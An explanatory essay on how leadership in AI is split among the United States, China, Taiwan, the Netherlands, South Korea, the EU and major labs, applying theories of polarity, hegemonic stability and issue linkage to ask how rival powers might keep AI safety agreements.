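# When Different Powers Lead Different Parts of AI: Stability, Cooperation and Safety Standards

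## Which powers lead which parts of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on trained models, chips, data centres, electricity, researchers and laws, among other things. No country or company leads in all of them. American companies offer the most capable models, and the United States has most of the computing power. Chinese companies publish the strongest models that anyone can download, and more than half of the world's new industrial robots go into Chinese factories. One company in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. The European Union has written the most detailed rules.

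Each such part of AI is a *domain*. A *domain lead* is an advantage in one domain that rivals cannot match soon. A lead that a rival will close in three months is much weaker than one that rivals need a decade to close. A *pole*, a term from international relations, is an actor strong enough that the others must take its choices into account. A *multipolar AI ecosystem* has three or more poles.

The powers that lead in AI can be states or companies, and it is often unclear which. Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OpenAI alone released 19, almost four times as many as South Korea, the third-ranked country. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal treats the leading American laboratories as geopolitical actors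 in their own right. They could set safety standards before governments do, and they could cut a weak state off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules.

Their independence has limits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, so the state could punish the company but apparently could not do without it immediately. In China, Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, although its interests sometimes differ from those of the technology companies. An American laboratory is therefore a pole of its own at least some of the time, while a Chinese one probably adds to the power of the Chinese state.

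### The leads, domain by domain

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. Most frontier models are *closed*, meaning users can reach them only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

In the table, the figures for closed models come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and those for open-weight models come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The shares of computing power come from Segal, and the figures for investment, robots, papers and patents come from Stanford HAI.

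| Domain | Leader | Size of the lead and how it is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier models | United States | Seven months ahead of China on average from 2023 to 2025, never less than four or more than 14 |
| Open-weight models | China | About three months ahead of the best American model in December 2026 |
| Computing power | United States | About 75% of the world's total in May 2025, against 15% for China |
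| Private investment | United States | $285.9 billion in 2025, up 160% in a year; China $12.4 billion, up 32% |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Almost every leading AI chip; some production in the United States since 2025 |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | The only commercial supplier of the most advanced type |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Two of the three leading makers |
| Industrial robots | China | 54% of installations in 2024, up from 51% in 2023 and 21% in 2013 |
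| Energy | China in supply, United States in data-centre use | China generates more than twice as much electricity |
| Research papers | China | 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, against 7.3% for the United States |
| Patents | China | 74% of AI patents granted in 2024, up from under 20% about a decade earlier |
| Rule-making | European Union | The most detailed AI law, with recent delays |

Several competing American companies share the lead in closed models. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of different models. Counts of models are a rougher measure. Epoch AI keeps a list of "notable" models, chosen for technical advances, historical importance or citations, and for 2025 it has 50 from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Comparing these figures with the 2024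 counts that Segal gives (40 American, 15 Chinese and three European) would wrongly suggest rapid Chinese growth, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. On the updated list, the number of releases fell in every major region in 2025.

China's lead in open-weight models is recent. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key releases by year. Those of 2023 came from Meta and the French company Mistral, while those from February to August 2026 all came from Chinese companies. The leading open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is some months behind the best closed models. Its nearest American rival, Amazon's Ergo, came out only on 1 December 2026.

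The lead in computing power is much wider. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, and finds that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of it, and those of the Chinese company Huawei provide a small but growing share. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Below first place, though, the number of data centres is a poor measure of strength because it ignores how much computing power each one holds. Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523) both have more data centres than China (449), which has far more AI computing power than either.

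Investment has moved in the same direction. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) notes that American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024. In 2025 it was 23 times China's. These figures leave out Chinese state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which invest both for profit and for state priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is a substantial addition, but it is less than American private investment in 2025 alone.

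Single companies matter most in hardware. Typically, an American firm such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates it. The high-bandwidth memory that supplies the chip with data comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. These look like the most durable leads in the table, since a newcomer at any layer needs capital, specialised equipment and expertise that took decades to build. TSMC's American expansion spreads the risk of an earthquake or a blockade, but fabrication still depends on TSMC.

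China's robot figures are an imperfect measure of AI because they count programmable manipulators with at least three axes, which need not contain any AI. Most of these machines are on production lines, and the figures do show where the factories are that could use more capable ones. Driverless cars are a clearer example of AI, and China and the United States look more even there. Waymo, an American service, reached about 450,000 trips a week in 2025. Apollo Go in China completed 11 million fully driverless rides over the year, or roughly 210,000 a week, after growth of 175%.

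Leadership in energy is hard to judge because high electricity use is a need as much as a strength, and that need grows with every new data centre. By the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts, close to what New York state uses at its peak. American data centres use the most electricity, followed by China's and then Europe's. China has a larger electricity supply, so its developers are more likely to be limited by chips than by electricity.

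China leads AI research in volume and the United States leads in influence, though almost all the trends here run against the United States. China produces the most AI publications and receives the most citations (20.6% of the total in 2024, against 12.6% for the United States), although the database lacks a country for 39% of the papers. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the United States led China by 46 to 41 in 2024, down from 64 to 33 in 2021. China also receives most AI patent grants, but American patents attract 52% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, against 30% for Chinese ones. Patterson reports that 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

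A lead in rule-making differs from all of these because others can decline to follow. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, describe three diverging approaches to regulation. The American federal government loosened its already light rules in 2025. Europe's regulatory efforts have faced significant delays. China is trying to lead international coordination through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

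### Why points and months give different impressions

The most quoted comparison of American and Chinese models is the 2.7% gap that Stanford HAI reported between the best of each on Arena as of March 2026. The best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The comparison is already several model generations old.

Arena scores work like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins. On the usual Elo formula, a difference of 39 points gives the American model an expected share of the votes of

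1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

or 56 votes in 100. That is a small advantage, and it is the meaningful part of the figure. The percentage is close to meaningless, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Subtract 1,000 from every score and nothing changes about the models or the votes, yet the same 39 points turn into a lead of 8.4%.

A gap in time measures how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. This gap can grow even when neither model's score changes. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because another 29 days had passed.

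When the frontier speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability points grows. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capability, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of eight points equals a lag of about seven months. But for open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI reports an average gap of eight points and an average lag of only four months. If both averages are right, the frontier has lately moved at something like 24 points a year.

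Which country leads also depends on the test. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded first place on Arena several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 on was American. Arena measures which answers people prefer, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high rank there partly reflects adaptation to the platform. Epoch AI's index is probably the better guide to capability. On narrower skills, the gap can be far larger than either source suggests. In a July 2026 study of cyberattack ability, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

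Someone choosing a model for office work can reasonably rely on the figure of 56 votes in 100. A government that wants to know how long a rival will be the only one with a dangerous capability needs the gap in months on a test of that capability. Even this measure covers only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Two poles or many

Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", citing the concentration of models and computing power in the United States and China. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope for an advantage in some part of the supply chain, but he doubts that this will make them independent. If frontier models continue to require enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, few countries can afford them. If AI systems start to speed up AI research itself, the leaders will get further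 ahead and the middle powers will never catch up.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in 2026 that the AI race may be turning multipolar. It said governments increasingly see reliance on foreign AI as a danger and are changing how they spend as a result. Defence budgets have risen to levels not seen since the early Cold War, and part of that money goes to AI with both military and civilian uses. Israel, South Korea, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the European Union are building up industries that make this dual-use AI. Silicon Valley itself grew out of military contracts. Sovereignty policies also encourage domestic AI industries, because governments accept more expensive or less mature products to have their own suppliers.

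If investors lose patience with the cost of frontier development, attention could shift to cheaper open models that are good enough for most purposes. Chatham House distinguishes three races: to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two.

Some evidence supports the claim about spreading. Generative AI has reached 61% of the population in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th by Stanford HAI's count. The figures on production support Segal. European private investment in AI grew by 7% in 2025 while American investment grew by 160%, and Europe released two notable models. The argument from cheaper models is also incomplete. The best cheap models are mostly Chinese, so a country that builds on them partly swaps one foreign supplier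 for another. This dependence is milder, since nobody can take back weights that a user has already downloaded, but the country still needs a supplier for the next version. Chatham House calls its own scenarios speculative.

Research ties offer a third picture. Gallo and colleagues used three decades of data to compare the number of papers each pair of countries co-wrote with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given their total collaborations. They did the same for citations. The United States and China collaborate less than expected, and the shortfall has grown since 2000. Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have drawn closer to both powers. South Korea and Taiwan, which supply the memory and processors for American data centres, have moved towards China and away from the United States.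 The collaboration data end in 2021, before the main American chip controls, so the pattern may have changed since. The findings suggest that research is centred on two powers, with some countries linked to both, and that a country can lean towards one power in research and the other in trade.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a pole. If a pole must be able to build frontier AI by itself, only two states qualify, one of them perhaps only partly. If a pole is any actor whose choices others must take into account, then Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands arguably qualify through the chip supply chain, the European Union through its market and laws, and several American companies do too. By this wider definition, AI is already multipolar, though power is very unequally distributed. Small poles may not be able to use their leverage freely. Taiwan, for example, depends on the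 United States for its security, so it is unlikely to withhold chips from American buyers over a disagreement about AI policy.

### Complementary and rival leads

The number of poles may matter less for relations between the powers than how their leads fit together. Two leads are *complementary* when each side needs what the other has. Patterson's example is Nvidia, which dominates the market for the advanced chips that China wants but relies on critical minerals whose supply China dominates. Leads are *rival* when both sides want the same thing and one side's gain is the other's loss. Having the most capable model is a rival lead, because only one developer can have it at a time and the runner-up gains nothing from the leader's being ahead.

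A rough test of whether one side depends on the other's lead is to ask what would happen if that lead vanished. American chip designers would be in trouble without Chinese minerals, whereas Chinese developers would lose no customers and would move up a place in the rankings if America's closed frontier models disappeared.

The distinction between complementary and rival leads is not fixed. Complementary leads give each side a reason to keep trading, but also a means of pressure. The United States and China both now use their chokepoints, which are supply steps controlled by so few actors that those actors can cut others off. The natural response is to build a replacement at home. China's latest five-year plan raises investment in AI technologies for self-reliance, and the United States has brought part of TSMC's production onto its own soil. Each such project that succeeds turns a complementary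 lead into a rival one. But constraints can also push a country into a domain where it has less competition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' turn to other kinds of progress partly to the limits they face and partly to government policy.

A world with both kinds of lead raises questions about stability, cooperation and safety standards. The leading states' power to hurt one another might restrain them, or it might give each a reason to strike first at the other's supplies. It is also unclear whether powers that lead in different domains can use that difference to reach agreements and keep them. A developer with several rivals close behind might hold to its safeguards, join the others in raising them, or drop them to stay ahead.

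## What political scientists say about stability among several great powers

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether the world is safer with one great power, two or several. The early texts deal with armies and nuclear weapons, but the argument depends on how well rivals can watch, restrain and bargain with one another. Rival AI powers face the same difficulties in doing these things.

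Political scientists disagree partly because they define "stability" differently. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer define it as the probability that a system keeps its essential features: no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and no large-scale war breaks out. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist on the other side, required both durability and peaceful adjustment in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he required only durability, and he later called his earlier mixing of the two a mistake, as Monteiro recounts in *Unrest Assured* (2011). The same system can therefore be stable under one definition and unstable under another. Deutsch and Singer's definition excludes a peaceful world under one dominant power, whereas a long-lasting system counts as stable under Waltz's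 later definition even if wars are frequent.

### Two powers or many

Waltz had in mind the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Neither could therefore expect to gain by striking first. Both could also restrain their allies. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them withdraw, and it could anger them without serious harm to itself. With only two powers, each knows where the main threat comes from and cannot leave it for someone else to deal with. Among several, each may hope that another will take on the burden of stopping an aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped with Germany in the 1930s.

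In his 1979 book Waltz added that two rivals watch each other closely and respond quickly to every gain, before it grows into a large imbalance. He accepted that this vigilance tends to make them overreact to each other, but he thought the tendency of several powers to miscalculate was worse, because miscalculation is more likely to end in a general war. Waltz (2000) still held that competition is more complicated among several powers than between two, partly because they are less certain of one another's capabilities.

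*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) sets out two arguments that a world of many powers is more stable than a world of two. The first is that in a two-power world every dispute divides the same two sides, so each comes to see the other simply as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on the next, and states in the middle can mediate. The second is that each power has less attention to spare for any one rival, which should make arms races less likely. In Deutsch and Singer's model, even systems of many powers eventually destroy themselves, but tight two-power systems are considerably less stable in both the short and the long run.

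### How each side reads the number of pairs

Both arguments use the same arithmetic. A group of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a power that divides its attention equally among its rivals gives each one 1/(n − 1) of it.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Waltz treats each relationship counted in the second column as something that can go wrong. Five powers have ten relationships to manage, and each government must also guess how the others will align. Deutsch and Singer see the same ten relationships as opportunities for ties that cut across any one quarrel, and they put more weight on the third column.

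A simple arms-race model shows the assumptions behind each reading. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson supposed that a power adds arms in proportion to its rival's arms, at a rate k, and holds back in proportion to its own, at a rate a, because of the cost. Between two equal powers, the race escalates without limit if k is greater than a. Among n equal powers that each respond in full to every rival, it does so if (n − 1)k is greater than a. With k at 0.5 and a at 1, two powers reach a stable level of arms but five do not, since 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is close to Waltz's view that two great powers are more stable than several.

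If each power instead responds only to the share of a rival's arms that it believes is aimed at itself, which is 1/(n − 1), the total response falls back to k however many powers there are. Divided attention therefore cancels the effect of the extra rivals but does not make many powers safer than two. To conclude that they are safer, Deutsch and Singer must also assume that a state has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards war. If the minimum were 30%, three powers that divided their attention equally could reach it, but five could not. Real powers, however, can focus on one rival and neglect the rest.

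The first version of the sum seems to fit closed frontier models better. A country can discount tanks on another country's border, but a developer that takes the lead in capability is ahead of every other developer. Robots and chip factories are easier to discount because their owners compete in particular markets.

### One dominant power

After the Soviet collapse, most scholars expected American dominance to be brief. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no state could win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so the contest for world leadership, a major cause of earlier wars, had ended. He also thought the United States had the means and the motive to calm regional disputes, and that weaker states did better by joining it than opposing it. In his view, the main danger was that the United States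 would withdraw from world affairs.

Monteiro accepts that a world with one great power has no great-power wars, but he finds many other wars in it. The United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years make up less than 10% of the country's history but account for more than 25% of its years at war. He argues that a dominant power ends up fighting weaker states that resist when it defends or extends its position, and that those states fight one another if it withdraws. He does not claim to have tested this argument systematically, since the period was too short.

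Wohlforth's argument for the stability of a single dominant power depends on that power having an advantage in every underlying element of power at once. Divided leads in AI do not meet this condition, because the United States trails in some domains and buys its chips from Taiwan.

### What past wars show

Wayman argues that Waltz and his critics could both be right because they were partly talking about different things. Waltz's case for two powers concerns the distribution of power, while the case for many powers largely concerns the pattern of friendship and hostility. A system is "power bipolar" when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without allies. It is "cluster bipolar" when most states belong to one of two hostile blocs and few stand between them. The Second World War had two blocs but several great powers that needed one another.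 By the early 1970s, Europe had two superpowers and much looser blocs.

To test this, Wayman used the Correlates of War data on the major powers, which numbered between four and eight from 1815 to 1965. He took readings roughly every five years and compared them with the amount of war in the next five years, measured in nation-months (one nation-month is one state at war for one month). He counted power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of all major-power capabilities.

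By that measure, power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the interstate wars involving major powers began in those years, so wars were not more frequent when there were more poles. They were, however, larger. Three-quarters of the wars under multipolar power were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those under bipolar power were of low magnitude. This correlation is weaker with other cut-off points but has the same direction.

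The results for alliances are much less consistent. A move towards more separate alliance groupings tended to precede less war in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1) but more war in the nineteenth (0.31). Governments that expected war may have left their blocs to keep their options open, but Wayman could not test this explanation.

In 1975, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had reached the opposite result for the twentieth century using the pair count itself. He counted alliance clusters among all states and found that more pairs of clusters went with more war (a correlation of 0.32). Wayman objects that this treats small and great powers alike. In 1960, Finland and Mongolia formed the world's eleventh cluster, which raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55. NATO added no more to the count. Any count of AI poles has the same problem if it gives a country with two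 notable models the same weight as one with 50.

Later work has not settled the matter. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* applies five measures of polarity to wars from 1816 to 1992 and finds initial support for a link between more poles and longer wars. This fits the earlier result but is hardly independent of it, since longer wars also produce more nation-months. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009) attributes the contradictions in this literature to the lack of a common definition of polarity. Geller and Singer acknowledge that studies of whole systems have yielded less than studies of pairs of states, but they think some consistent findings remain.

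The evidence is thin. A century and a half of data gives only about 30 five-year observations, and the two world wars strongly affect any measure of the size of wars. None of the correlations in *Bipolarity and War* accounts for more than half of the variation in war, and the tests do not control for other causes. For AI, the most useful finding is probably that the number of powers and the pattern of their ties vary almost independently (the correlations between the two over the whole period are 0.01 and 0.12). This means we cannot infer from two countries' dominance in frontier models whether other countries will align with them.

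### Who supplies the rules

A separate literature concerns who will bear the burden of arrangements that benefit everyone. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy by keeping its markets open to imports, lending abroad and supplying money in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was not yet willing. He concluded that a stable world economy needs a single country to stabilise it. Robert Keohane later named this view *hegemonic stability theory*. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold the rules.

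The reasoning starts from public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute, so each state would prefer that others provide them. A very large state may gain so much from a public good that it provides it alone, while the others benefit without contributing.

Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can outlast the leader who set it up, because institutions show who is keeping the rules, make new agreements easier to reach and give governments a reputation to lose. Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group can also supply the good from the start. Suppose each contributor to a safety research programme spends 10 units, and each contribution is worth 4 units to every power, including those that don't contribute. A single contributor loses 6 units and two contributors lose 2 each, but three gain 2 each (3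 × 4 − 10).

A group of exactly three powers has a good chance of holding together. If one leaves, the other two are losing money and will probably stop, so the one that left gets nothing. Leaving a group of four is more tempting because the remaining three still gain by carrying on. The power that left then receives 12 without contributing, instead of the 6 it received as a member. This reasoning assumes that members can see who has stopped contributing, which is harder for safety work inside a laboratory than for a tariff.

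Some evidence suggests that leadership has spread. In *Multipolar or Multiplex?* (2023), Amitav Acharya and Louis Goodman rank states by their capacity to lead and to organise cooperation instead of by wealth or arms. They find a shift away from American leadership in treaties signed since the Second World War. Treaties are better evidence of who organises cooperation than of whether states comply with them.

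In AI, the powers able to lead may again differ from those willing to lead. The European Union has the most detailed rules but few frontier developers, while the countries with those developers have written fewer rules. Kindleberger would presumably see a resemblance to the 1930s. Snidal's reply is more hopeful. Few states and companies build frontier models, so a group large enough to make safety work worthwhile could still be small.

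### Power that differs by issue

Most polarity theorists add up a state's resources and treat the total as its power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye questioned this in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), a study of politics among countries with many economic and social ties. They proposed that where force is of little use, each issue has its own distribution of power. A state can be dominant in shipping but weak in oil, and it may find it hard to use its strength in shipping to get its way on oil. On the usual view, by contrast, the strongest military power gets its way on every issue because it can threaten to use its strength anywhere.

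They also distinguished two kinds of dependence. *Sensitivity* is how much a change abroad harms a country before it has time to adjust its policies. *Vulnerability* is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. If a supplier cuts off two countries and only one can find a substitute within months, both are sensitive, but only the country without a substitute is seriously vulnerable.

This distinction is a better way to classify leads in AI than their size. A foreign company that lost access to the next Chinese open-weight model would lose some quality, but it could soon switch to an American model. A chipmaker cut off from ASML's lithography machines would have no substitute. The Netherlands therefore has more leverage over chipmakers than its small role in AI development suggests, at least until someone builds a competing machine.

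David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) explains why such leverage may not work elsewhere. Political resources are much less *fungible* than money, which its owner can turn into almost anything. A resource that works in one situation can be useless or even harmful in another. Baldwin therefore thought it close to meaningless to call a state powerful without saying whom it can influence, and to do what. Some seemingly puzzling failures of strong states happened because the states had the wrong kind of strength for the task.

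The Netherlands can stop a Chinese chipmaker from buying new lithography machines, but it would struggle to make an American laboratory publish its safety tests, because the laboratory does not buy those machines. The Dutch government would have to threaten TSMC, and carrying out the threat would hurt Dutch interests and most of the world's chip users as well as the laboratory. Segal's suggestion that American laboratories could cut off a weak state in a dispute over tax is more plausible, because the state uses their models directly and they would lose only one small market.

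Computing power is probably the AI resource most like money, because its owner can use it to train a model, run a service for an ally or rent it out. A lead in industrial robots has fewer uses outside manufacturing. Researchers have used formal models of linked agreements to study when leads in two different areas can support a bargain. Baldwin's argument suggests that any such deal requires each side to be able to withhold something the other needs.

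### Where the theories fit AI and where they do not

Waltz's argument that two powers are more stable than several depends on each being able to judge the other's strength. Governments could count warheads and tanks, though imperfectly. Even the ranking of AI models depends on the test used, and laboratories may have stronger models they haven't released. Two AI powers could therefore make the mistakes Waltz expected from several, and they might also overreact. Computing power is easier to estimate because chips and data centres are physical, but counting them reveals little about how well a developer uses them.

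The theories also assume that power shifts slowly enough for governments to notice and respond. Measuring power every five years was reasonable for armies and heavy industry, but it would miss the whole shift to Chinese leadership in open-weight models. Chip fabrication and lithography still change slowly, so polarity theory applies better to leads in this hardware than to rankings of models.

A more serious problem with applying the Cold War argument to AI is that it depends on the great powers being self-sufficient. Wayman argues that wars in two-power systems are small because a superpower can abandon a reckless ally. Germany could not do this in 1914 because Austria-Hungary was its only European ally, so it supported Austria-Hungary even into a general war. Segal calls AI bipolar, but the United States, the stronger of his two poles, depends on chips from Taiwan. A conflict over the island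 would directly threaten the American lead, so the United States could not treat it as a minor ally's quarrel. Judged by self-sufficiency, AI is less bipolar than the counts of models suggest.

AI developers also have nothing like a second-strike capability. One that falls behind cannot reliably make the leader lose too, although some proposals for deterrence by sabotage try to create such a threat.

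The ties between countries look more reassuring, because the countries that Gallo and colleagues found drawing closer to both the United States and China in research could in principle mediate. But joint papers are a weaker bond than an alliance, and several of these countries are military allies of the United States. Cross-cutting ties can also tempt a rival to inflame disputes. Wayman gives the example of the Soviet Union, which won favour with militant Arab states by arming them against Israel. In AI, a power could similarly stir up a dispute over chips or data to split its rival's partners.

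Finally, the theories and data treat states as the only actors, so the United States and China form a single pair. If Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI are counted as separate poles, and Chinese companies as part of the Chinese state, there are six actors and 15 pairs. Six pairs are between American companies, and the US government could enforce an agreement between them. Four are between that government and companies it can regulate, though the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it may also depend on them. The other five are between China and an American actor, with no common authority over both, and these are the relationships that polarity theory was built to describe.

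## When leads in different domains make agreements easier to keep

Without a common authority to enforce it, an agreement between China and an American government or company lasts only as long as each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. *Issue linkage* can strengthen that preference by tying agreements in several domains together, so that breaking one puts the others at risk.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known linkages of their day came from countries trying to extend their strength on one issue to another. They added a reason for linking issues based on mutual interest, drawn from the economics of exchange. If one agreement would mainly benefit country A and another would mainly benefit country B, each might fail by itself because one country gains too little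 from it, but both countries could gain from the pair.

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane made a similar point in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). Their example was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Japan accepted limits on battleships. Alongside the treaty, Japan gave Britain and the United States guarantees about trade in China and won recognition of its claim to territory it had taken from Germany. Axelrod and Keohane also warned that some linkage is closer to blackmail, where a state threatens to act against its own interest unless others make concessions. This can leave everyone worse off.

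Mutual gain explains why two powers would sign a linked deal but not why they would keep it, since each might do better still by cheating while the other complies.

### When cheating pays

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. If the two sides expect to meet again, a side that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later.

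Suppose that any breach ends the agreement for good. Let g be the one-time gain from cheating, v the value per period of continued cooperation, and δ the weight that a side gives to the next period compared with this one. A cheater gains g now and loses v in every later period, which is worth

vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + … = v·δ/(1 − δ)

Each side therefore keeps the agreement if

g ≤ v·δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + v)

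If next year's benefits count for three-quarters as much as this year's, δ is 0.75. Impatience lowers δ, and so does doubt about whether the agreement will still matter next year. A government that expected its lead in AI to make later retaliation harmless would have a very low δ, and few agreements would give it enough reason to comply.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two sides that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however much they value the future.

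### A worked example

Suppose power A leads in closed frontier models and power B leads in open-weight models, and they agree to test new models of both kinds for dangerous abilities before release. In closed models, A would gain a lot by skipping the tests (g = 6) because it could extend its lead, and it gets only modest value from B's testing (v = 2). B is too far behind to gain much by skipping them (g = 1), but it benefits greatly from A's testing (v = 4). In open-weight models, the positions are reversed. These numbers are invented, but the pattern could arise wherever each power leads in something that the other worries about.

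| Agreement | A's g | A's v | B's g | B's v | Lowest δ at which both comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models alone | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Open-weight models alone | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both, linked | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.54 |

A separate agreement lasts only if the side more tempted to cheat will keep it. A needs δ ≥ 6/8 = 0.75 to keep the first agreement, although B would keep it at 0.2. Under a linked agreement, a breach in either domain ends cooperation in both. A cheater would do best to cheat in both at once, gaining 6 + 1 = 7 and losing 2 + 4 = 6 in every later period. Cooperation therefore holds if 7 ≤ 6·δ/(1 − δ), which requires δ ≥ 7/13, or about 0.54.

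At δ = 0.65, for example, A would cheat on a separate agreement about closed models, because it would gain 6 and lose future benefits worth only 3.7. It would keep a separate agreement about open-weight models, because cheating would gain it 1 and lose it 7.4. If the two agreements are linked, A would gain 7 by cheating on both but lose 11.1, so it complies with both. A's promise about closed models is believable because A needs B's restraint in open-weight models. The same calculation applies to B.

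*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) worked out this logic for companies that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives a simple case in which two firms share a market equally, and either can take all of it once by undercutting the other. A high price then needs δ ≥ 0.5. In a second market, the firms' next meeting is effectively twice as far away, which raises the threshold to 0.707. If a price cut in one market starts a price war in both, the firms can keep prices high in both from δ = 0.618. Customers lose when firms do this, but the theory applies equally well to a cartel and a safety agreement. *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (McGinnis, 1986) had already applied similar reasoning to states, showing that linking prisoner's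 dilemmas can allow cooperation in games where it would be irrational if each game were played alone.

### What happens when the leads change

The benefit of linkage comes from differences between the domains. If both powers have g = 6 and v = 2 in both domains, linkage doubles both the gain from cheating and the punishment, so the condition becomes 12 ≤ 4·δ/(1 − δ) and the threshold is still 0.75.

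Linking domains can help even when they are identical. Li and Powell (2018), in *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations*, show this for games in which the temptation to cheat varies. Suppose cooperation is worth v = 2 per period, and the gain from cheating, g, is equally likely to be 2 or 10 each period. An agreement in a single domain holds in the high-temptation periods only if δ, the weight the parties put on the next period, is at least 10/12, or 0.83. When many such domains are linked, high temptations in some are offset by low ones in others, and the threshold falls towards 0.75, the value for the average gain of 6. The parties must still suspend cooperation in the rare periods when temptation is high almost everywhere. Linkage helps less if one research breakthrough raises the temptation in every domain at once, as it might in AI. Spagnolo (1999), in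 *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, considers firms whose payoffs in one market depend on how they are doing in others. Linkage can then help even between identical markets, because losing two sources of income together hurts more than twice as much as losing one.

For a link to help, a power strongly tempted to cheat in one domain must find the agreement in the other easier to keep. Differences between the powers are not enough. If A has g = 6 and v = 2 in both domains while B has g = 1 and v = 4 in both, A needs 0.75 with or without a link. A power's temptation may be stronger in the domain where it is behind, since it may cheat to catch up.

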